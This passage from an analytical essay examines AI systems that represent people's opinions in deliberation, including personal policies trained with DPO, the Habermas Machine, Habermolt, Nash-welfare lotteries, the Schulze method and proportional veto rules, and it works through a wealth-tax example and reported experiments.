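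Critics make similar complaints even about systems in which people write their own opinions. An article in Communications of the ACM disputes that isolated exchanges with a machine count as deliberation, and Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's design gives humans a secondary role. If policies wrote the opinions instead, people would have an even smaller role.

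The best reply is that people often would not participate otherwise, so a rough stand-in may be an improvement. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that only about 8% to 13% of people typically accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, where a cross-section of the public meets to discuss an issue. Most of the rest leave such questions to parties, which represent them crudely. Gudiño-Rosero sees personal models as a way for citizens to express a view on each policy without studying hundreds of policies.

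A model can also help people think through their opinions instead of standing in for them. Revel and Pénigaud propose a system that questions people about their opinions, offers them facts and opposing arguments, and then summarises what everyone has concluded. This takes more of people's time than delegation does, and the model could push them towards the views it tends to express, which Revel and Pénigaud also worry about.

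### Permission, correction and blame

Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book still shapes the philosophy of representation, separated several standards that people apply to representatives. These standards, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also fit personal policies well. A clone does well on descriptive representation, which means resembling the person. Jarrett and colleagues' digital representative does well on substantive representation, which means acting in the person's interest. Formalistic representation is a separate standard that concerns how the representative got the position and whether the people represented can punish or remove it, and a policy that fails this standard can't make up for it by being accurate.

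Permission has to come from the person, and it means little if they don't understand what they are agreeing to. Revel and Pénigaud contrast AI systems with voting, where everyone can see that each person counts once and knows that everyone else can see it too. A language model's scores don't give people this assurance. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a related concern from the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method.

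Blair and Larson's language shows how easy it can be to overlook permission. One of their methods picks a statement by lottery, with the odds set so that no subgroup could do better with its proportional share of the probability. They describe such a lottery as one that all parties have "implicitly agreed to". The mathematics shows only that no subgroup's policies would score an alternative higher on those terms, and the people whose opinions the policies model may never have heard of the lottery.

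*Habermolt* lets users correct their agent's mistakes by editing its notes, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email also shows them the action that a model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users with an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agent's opinions, or they may not have checked them.

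When someone edits their agent's notes, the platform can't tell whether the agent had misrepresented them or they have changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user, because a misrepresentation should lead to a correction of everything the agent has already contributed on the subject, while a change of mind need not. At present, an edit affects only future contributions, and the user has to find and fix the old ones by hand. A policy trained with DPO would be harder to correct than notes in plain language, because nobody can find a mistaken belief about family farms in its weights and delete it.

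Blame is harder to assign when a language model represents someone. Pitkin thought that people should judge representatives by the reasons they give for going against their constituents' wishes. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice, even if that reason played no part in it. Revel and Pénigaud concede that people rationalise too, but they argue that a politician or a judge, unlike a model, can be held liable and cares about the principles involved.

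The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that representation can work through selection, when people pick a representative who already wants what they want. A personal policy is loosely similar, because its developer builds it to match the person, and one could argue that a good match makes punishment unnecessary. But selection works only if people can recognise a good match, and participants in PRISM-X tended to find a model personal when they just liked its answers. Someone also has to answer for the policy when the match is bad, and the organisers who chose the model and the procedure seem the natural candidates.

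Revel and Pénigaud raise another worry, which grows as policies become more accurate. Democratic theorists value the gap between people and their representatives because it leaves people free to object that they have been misrepresented. If organisers believed that a policy captured someone perfectly, they might think a person who objected to it was mistaken about their own views. A rule that the person always overrides the policy would prevent this, and it should apply even when the person contradicts what they wrote last week.

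### How far the fourth step goes

Whether predicting a person's opinions is enough for a policy to stand in for them depends on what standing in involves. If researchers use policies to rehearse a procedure before inviting real people, as Jarrett and colleagues intend, a wrong prediction wastes some effort but doesn't take away anyone's say. The Habermas Machine uses predictions to narrow many drafts down to a few, which participants then rank themselves. A wrong prediction there can remove a draft that a participant would have loved, but they can still reject the drafts that remain.

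Having a policy speak for an absent member is a bigger step, but it seems defensible if the member has agreed to it, the group knows that a policy is speaking, the policy can abstain, and the decision stays open until the member has had a real chance to object. A binding vote without that chance does not seem defensible. Revel and Pénigaud reject binding uses of AI-generated collective judgements altogether, and their reasons apply at least as strongly to a policy that votes for one person. Current policies also predict individuals' opinions too poorly to justify such a vote.

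An experiment could test the middle case. Groups would discuss a question with one randomly chosen member absent, represented either by their personal policy or by a friend they had briefed. The absent member would then read the discussion and say separately whether they would have made the same points, whether they agree with the resulting statement, and whether they accept it as the group's decision. They could also veto the statement. The friend would be a fairer standard for the policy than perfection. The researchers would have to make sure that absent members read the result because, judging by *Habermolt*'s record, a low veto rate could just mean that nobody had looked.

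## Combining personal policies into a group statement

Even if every member of a group has a personal policy and has agreed to its use, the group still needs a way to combine these policies into one text. Blair and Larson propose two methods. The first produces a lottery over texts in which every member has a proportional share of influence. The second searches for the single text that is best for the least satisfied member. Either method could use policies trained with DPO, but their experiments on real opinions used only prompted policies.

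### The tree of possible texts

Both methods arrange the possible texts in a tree. The root is an empty text, each branch adds a token, and each path from the root to an end marker is a complete statement. A drafting model, prompted with the question and all the members' opinions, proposes a few likely tokens at each step. If it proposes two tokens at each of 50 steps, the tree contains about $10^{15}$ statements.

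The drafting model generates these statements, and the members' policies only score them. A statement that the model would never generate can't win, however much the members would have liked it. Blair and Larson criticise earlier systems for letting a language model shape the range of outcomes, and their own method only partly avoids this.

Member $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$, which gives two scores for a complete text $y$:

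$$U_i^{\text{prob}}(y) = \pi_i(y), \qquad U_i^{\log}(y) = \beta \log \pi_i(y)$$

For any one member, probability and log probability always rank texts in the same order. The two scores differ once chance is involved, because averaging probabilities gives very different results from averaging their logarithms. The lottery uses probability, and the search for a single text uses log probability. Neither score subtracts a reference policy's score, so fluent texts score well for every member.

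### A lottery that no coalition can improve on

A lottery $p$ gives each text a chance of becoming the group's statement. A member's expected utility is the average of their scores, weighted by those chances:

$$u_i(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, \pi_i(y)$$

Blair and Larson choose the lottery $p$ that maximises the product of all the members' expected utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. The product is zero if any member's expected utility is zero, so maximising it discourages lotteries that neglect someone. This is equivalent to maximising $\sum_i \log u_i(p)$, which standard optimisation methods can do reliably once the texts are listed.

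Take two people and three texts about a wealth tax. The first person leans towards a heavy tax and the second towards none.

| Text | First person's policy | Second person's policy |
|---|---|---|
| X: a heavy wealth tax | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Y: no wealth tax | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Z: a moderate wealth tax | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the lottery picks X with probability $a$ and Y otherwise, the product of the two people's expected utilities is $(0.1 + 0.6a)(0.7 - 0.6a)$. This is highest at $a = 0.5$, where each person's expected utility is 0.4 and the product is 0.16. Always choosing Z would give each person 0.2, for a product of 0.04. The best lottery therefore splits evenly between X and Y and gives the compromise, Z, zero probability.

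That changes if the wealth-tax writer from the earlier sections joins the group with a policy of 0.1 for X, 0.1 for Y and 0.8 for Z. The best lottery then gives Z a 57% chance and X and Y about 21% each.

A computer can run the lottery one token at a time. The probability of choosing each next token is the total chance of the texts that continue with it, divided by the total chance of all texts still possible. In the two-person example, all three texts begin "The country should have". The next token is equally likely to be "a" or "no". After "a", "heavy" always follows, because "moderate" leads only to Z, which has no chance of being drawn. Blair and Larson prove that this procedure reproduces the lottery exactly.

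#### Why the lottery is stable

The fairness guarantee comes from an idea in game theory called the core. Imagine that a coalition $S$ may leave with its proportional share of the probability and spend it on any texts it likes. A lottery $p$ is in the core if no coalition can find another lottery $p'$ for which

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\, u_i(p') \ge u_i(p) \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } S$$

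with at least one member strictly better off. Here $n$ is the size of the group. The coalition's share is all that counts, as if the rest of the probability were worth nothing to it.

In the example, each person alone controls half the probability. The first person could put that half on X, but would get a utility of 0.35, less than the 0.40 they get from the even split. Neither person would therefore gain by leaving the even split. If the group always chose Z, each person would get 0.20 and could do better alone.

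Blair and Larson take the general result from earlier work, and the proof is short. Let $p^*$ be the best lottery, and move a tiny amount of probability from it to some text $y$. Since $p^*$ is already the best, the sum of logarithms can't rise, which means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(p^*)} \le n$$

This holds for every text, so it also holds for every lottery over texts. If a coalition $S$ could improve on $p^*$, each of its members would have a ratio of at least $n/|S|$, and one would have more. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible.

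Blair and Larson checked the result on a small tree of 81 texts with simulated members. They computed how much each possible coalition could gain by leaving. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery. When Blair and Larson instead chose the text with the highest total utility, coalitions could gain a great deal once the members' preferences became polarised.

#### Trouble with long texts

The guarantee is about the policies' probabilities, which are a strange measure of how much someone would value a full-length statement. Average perplexities in Blair and Larson's experiments include 2.87 and 4.18. If two 50-token statements had these perplexities, the first would be more than 100 million times as probable as the second. On the scale that the lottery uses, a member therefore gets practically all their utility from their favourite text and the texts closest to it in probability.

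This makes compromise very hard. Suppose five members each have a favourite text to which the other four give almost no probability. A compromise enters the lottery only if the members give it, on average, at least a fifth of the probability they give their favourites. For 50-token texts, if the favourites have a perplexity of 3, the compromise can have a perplexity of at most about 3.1. Otherwise the lottery amounts to publishing the favourite text of a randomly chosen member, which is fair in a sense, but few people would call the result a consensus.

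The size of the tree is a separate obstacle, because the optimisation needs a list of every text. Blair and Larson suggest choosing tokens in blocks, which shortens the tree. The lottery is then in the core relative to the remaining texts. They also prove that the loss from dropping texts has no upper limit. If both members of a pair give one text 0.9 and another 0.01, and the blocks exclude the first, the product falls from 0.81 to 0.0001.

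### One text for the worst-off member

Most groups want a statement, not a lottery ticket. For this case Blair and Larson look for the text with the highest score for whichever member likes it least:

$$\max_y \; \min_i \; \beta \log \pi_i(y)$$

In the two-person example, the lowest probability is 0.1 for both X and Y and 0.2 for Z, so the rule picks Z, the compromise that the lottery left out. The core guarantee doesn't extend to this rule, and Blair and Larson have no equivalent guarantee for single statements.

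Nobody can check $10^{15}$ texts, so they use two approximate searches. Finite lookahead examines every continuation a few tokens long, finds the one that gives the worst-off member the highest score, adds its first token to the statement and repeats. A search that considered only the next token might keep choosing noncommittal words. Looking further ahead allows it to accept a controversial word if a suitable qualification can follow, such as "a wealth tax, but not one so heavy that the rich leave". The second method, beam search, keeps the few partial statements that score best for the worst-off member. After either search, a language model tidies the ending, so the final text may differ slightly from the one the search found.

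### Exaggeration and comparing people

The two rules react very differently when one person's policy becomes more extreme. Suppose the first person's probabilities for X, Y and Z change from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), while the second person's stay the same. The lowest score is now 0.1 for X and 0.01 for both Y and Z. The worst-off rule therefore switches from Z to X, the first person's favourite, because their policy now gives Y and Z such low probabilities.

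Under the lottery, X's chance rises only from 50% to about 58%, and it would stop at 58.3% even if the first policy gave X all its probability. Judged by the original probabilities, exaggeration raises the first person's expected utility from 0.40 to 0.45 under the lottery, but from 0.20 to 0.70 under the worst-off rule. If the second person exaggerates just as much in favour of Y, the lottery returns to an even split, while all three texts have a lowest score of 0.01, so the worst-off rule no longer distinguishes the compromise from the other two.

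A policy can sharpen even when nobody lies. If the reference policy assigns the three texts equal probability, halving β in DPO turns (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) into roughly (0.91, 0.02, 0.07), which is enough for the worst-off rule to pick X. Training for longer on pairs with one-sided labels can have the same effect. Using different settings for different members would in effect give some of them more votes. With prompted policies, the wording of an opinion might matter in a similar way. Someone who calls every tax except the heaviest a disgrace may well get a sharper policy than the wealth-tax writer, whose opinion is qualified.

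The mistake is to compare one person's score directly with another's. Suppose the second person writes in an unusual style, and their policy assigns most of its probability to texts that the drafting model would never propose. X, Y and Z might then score 0.01, 0.07 and 0.02, a tenth of the original values, although the person's preferences among them haven't changed. The worst-off rule now picks Y, the second person's favourite, because that person's scores are low for every text. The lottery stays at an even split, because dividing one person's utilities by ten divides the product by ten for every possible lottery.

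Subtracting a reference policy's score would remove much of the effect of style, but it would not put people on a common scale. The constant in each person's implicit reward is unknown, and the policies may still differ in sharpness. Rescaling each person's scores so that their lowest-scoring draft gets 0 and their highest gets 1 would help in some cases, but the result would depend on which other drafts were in the pool.

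People can also write opinions designed to manipulate the model that reads them, as Gudiño-Rosero shows for AI-written consensus statements.

### Voting on finished drafts

The Habermas Machine deals with the comparison problem by using only each person's ranking of the draft group statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and the experiments behind it. Members of a small group each spend five minutes writing a private opinion, usually about 65 words long. A language model then drafts group statements, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.

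As Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, the system runs this simulated election on 16 drafts at a time and keeps only the winner. It repeats this until it has four winners, which the real members then rank. After the members write their critiques, the revised drafts go through the same two votes.

An earlier system by Bakker and colleagues predicted how strongly each person would agree with a statement, then combined these predictions using formulas that ranged from the group's total to the score of its most dissatisfied member. In their 2026 discussion of the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues explain why combining rankings seems safer. Adding up strengths of agreement assumes that they can be compared between people, and it may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a statement.

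The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time by counting how many members rank each one higher. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If the majorities form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories and favours the draft with the strongest ones. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is important when a language model has written 16 similar drafts.

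With only the two people from the example, every comparison ends in a one-to-one tie, which the method can't break. If the wealth-tax writer joins them, Z beats both X and Y by two votes to one. The sharpness of each person's policy doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. Using rankings doesn't stop people from manipulating the result by misstating their opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some might learn to do this to their advantage after using the system repeatedly.

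#### What participants thought

The evidence for the Habermas Machine is much stronger than any available for personal policies because it comes from people reading the machine's statements. In one of the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each group a mediator, offering them a large bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

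Critiques also helped. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check that they weren't just rewarding their own extra effort, the researchers had another set of groups compare statements from a version that was given their critiques with statements from one that wasn't. Members ranked the statements written with their critiques higher.

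#### Protecting minorities

Any rule that follows majorities can ignore a minority completely. If three people in a group of five rank X first, the Schulze method picks X, even if the other two would accept any option except X. In the experiments, the machine's statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the minority's size, and more weight than that after the critiques. Chooi and colleagues object that this is an average and guarantees nothing to any particular group.

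They propose a rule based on vetoes. A coalition can block a text if its share of the group, plus the share of possible texts that all its members prefer to that text, exceeds 100%. In the group of five, the two people who rank X last make up 40% of the group and prefer two of the three texts (67%) to it. The total is 107%, so they can block X. The texts that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core. It differs from the core in Blair and Larson's lottery because it contains single texts and needs only rankings.

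The table compares the rules on the two-person example.

| Rule | Original policies | First policy sharpens to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | Second policy gives each text a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the worst-off | Z | X | Y |
| Nash lottery | X 50%, Y 50% | X 58%, Y 42% | X 50%, Y 50% |
| Schulze method | Three-way tie | X and Y tie | Three-way tie |
| Proportional veto core | Z | Y or Z | Z |

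The veto rule selects the compromise in the original case. Exaggeration backfires because the sharpened policy rates Y and Z as equally bad, so the first person can no longer block Y, the text they like least.

To find an unblocked text, Chooi and colleagues sample many drafts, then repeatedly pick a member at random and remove that member's least favourite remaining draft. They prove that the number of drafts needed doesn't depend on the size of the group, but it can still be large. By their formula, it takes about 10,800 drafts, and almost as many judgements, to be 95% sure of a text that no coalition can block by more than 10 percentage points. No group of people would make that many judgements, so in practice the guarantee would depend on predicted preferences.

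Much smaller samples were enough in their tests, which used 100 simulated voters and 100 statements on each of six political topics. With just 20 voters and 20 statements, a veto rule almost always found a statement that no coalition among all 100 voters could block. The Schulze method did somewhat worse, and choosing the statement ranked first by the most voters did much worse.

Asking a language model to write a common-ground statement directly also worked well when the voters were politically mixed, but badly when they were all conservative. On abortion, a model given 20 of the conservatives' statements wrote texts that coalitions could block by 23 percentage points on average, worse than the 18 points for a statement picked at random. The model's statements evidently suited the general public better than these voters. The drafting model in Blair and Larson's method could have the same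 weakness.

#### Vague statements

Low and colleagues also use the Schulze method on *Habermolt*, but there each user's agent can write candidate statements as well as rank them. When a new candidate appears, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. The researchers used ten debates from the platform to compare this method with nine other ways of producing a statement. Two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the users compared with a plain summary, and how easily a policymaker could act on it.

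The platform's own method did best on representation but poorly on usefulness, where it scored 2.2 out of 5 with one judge and 1.5 with the other. A single prompt with an instruction to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 on usefulness. Low and colleagues conclude that representation and usefulness conflict, because a statement that names a deadline or a mechanism will lose some supporters. But the size of the conflict depends heavily on the judge. The GPT judge chose the specific statement over the plain summary in only 26% of its decisive comparisons, while the Claude judge chose it in 87%.

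A rule that protects the worst-off member probably makes a vague group statement more likely, since any detail may upset someone. For example, the wealth-tax writer's group could agree only that taxation should be fair.

### Several statements instead of one

A group that only wants to describe its opinions can use several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for producing a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. For 100 people and five statements, the method looks for a statement that a group of 20 would all rate highly, judging it by the lowest rating in that group. It then sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest.

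If the model's predictions and searches are perfect, no group of 20 or more people would all rate their assigned statements below some level, say "excellently", while all rating the same alternative statement at or above that level. This assumes that "excellently" means the same to everybody, so the method still compares people, but only through the labels of a shared scale.

Fish and colleagues tested the method on 100 Americans' opinions about abortion. They used GPT-4o to predict each person's rating of a statement from their written answers and their ratings of four other statements. When someone had rated two statements differently, the predictions ordered them correctly 87.4% of the time. This result is far better than the weak correlation Blair and Larson got from a prompted policy's likelihoods on the same subject, although GPT-4o was a stronger model and had more information about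 each person. Asking a model for a rating may work better than measuring how likely it is to write the statement.

The researchers then showed the five finished statements to a new sample of 100 people and assigned 20 people to each. Eighty-four said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people in ten hold one view, about nine-tenths of the words go to that view. They also allow for mistakes by the model, with a guarantee that weakens gradually as predictions get worse, covering only larger groups with stronger complaints. Blair and Larson's guarantee does not account for such mistakes. If a policy misrepresents its owner, the lottery is still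 in the core for the policies but may be far from the core for the people.

The two people who disagree about the wealth tax would both be happy with a list of two statements, X and Y, as a description of their views, but they would still not have decided whether to have a tax.

### How well the search worked

Blair and Larson tested their searches for a single statement on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, with four or five opinions each. Llama 3.1 8B drafted the statements and also served as each member's policy when prompted with that member's opinion. The researchers measured the perplexity of each finished statement under every member's policy, where lower is better, and reported the highest value, which belongs to the worst-off member.

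| Method | Worst-off member's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, imitated by prompting Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The differences are large, but the measure is very close to what beam search optimises. Beam search discards partial statements according to the worst-off member's perplexity, and the test scores the finished statement by the same quantity with the same model. The best of four drafts was also chosen by perplexity, but from only four candidates. Neither version of the Habermas Machine optimises for low perplexity, and a different language model wrote the original machine's statements, which alone would make them less probable under Llama. Two of those three statements also repeat one member's opinion almost word for word, so they may not show the system at its best.

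The questions were not very demanding either. All five people asked about the UK's ties with Europe wanted good or closer relations, and all four people asked about eating animals accepted it, mostly with conditions. Only the third question, whether this is a golden age of democracy, produced real disagreement. In the first run on that question, beam search produced a statement that we are not living in such an age, although two of the five members had said that we are. The best of the four drafts was an attempt to represent both sides, but that method had an average perplexity of 8.57 on this question, compared with 3.22 for beam search.

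A single word can reverse the meaning of a statement while changing its perplexity only slightly. If a member's policy gives "not" a probability of 1% in a 45-token statement, the perplexity is only about 11% higher than if the policy had given that token a probability of 100%. Predictable wording in the other 44 tokens can easily offset this increase.

Another experiment in Blair and Larson's appendix used a more independent test. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions, and both Gemma and Llama scored them. GPT-4.1 also read each member's opinion and ranked the statements from the six methods on that member's behalf. The table shows the worst rank each method received from any member's judge, averaged over the runs, so lower is better.

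| Method | Worst rank from GPT-4.1 | Perplexity under Gemma | Perplexity under Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 3.33 | 7.43 | 7.58 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 4.33 | 9.03 | 7.67 |
| Beam search | 5.07 | 7.84 | 10.16 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 5.33 | 9.75 | 7.67 |
| Habermas Machine, prompted | 5.40 | 17.11 | 12.48 |
| Finite lookahead | 5.80 | 8.01 | 8.49 |

Writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity for the worst-off member did best on all three measures. Beam search came second when Gemma both generated and scored the statements but fell to fifth when Llama scored them, so part of its advantage came from wording to which Gemma in particular assigns high probability. Widening the beam from four partial statements to eight raised the perplexity under Gemma from 7.84 to 12.56, which Blair and Larson attributed to discarding promising statements too early.

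The reactions are still GPT-4.1's predictions, and no member of any group read these statements. A fair comparison with the Habermas Machine would require asking the members themselves, as Tessler and colleagues did.

The success of the 50 drafts also weakens the case for DPO, because choosing among complete drafts doesn't require token scores, which were the main reason to prefer DPO to an ordinary reward model. Unless real readers prefer the results of token-by-token search, a group would probably do better to generate many drafts, use a reward model to predict how each member would rank them, and let the members vote on the top few.
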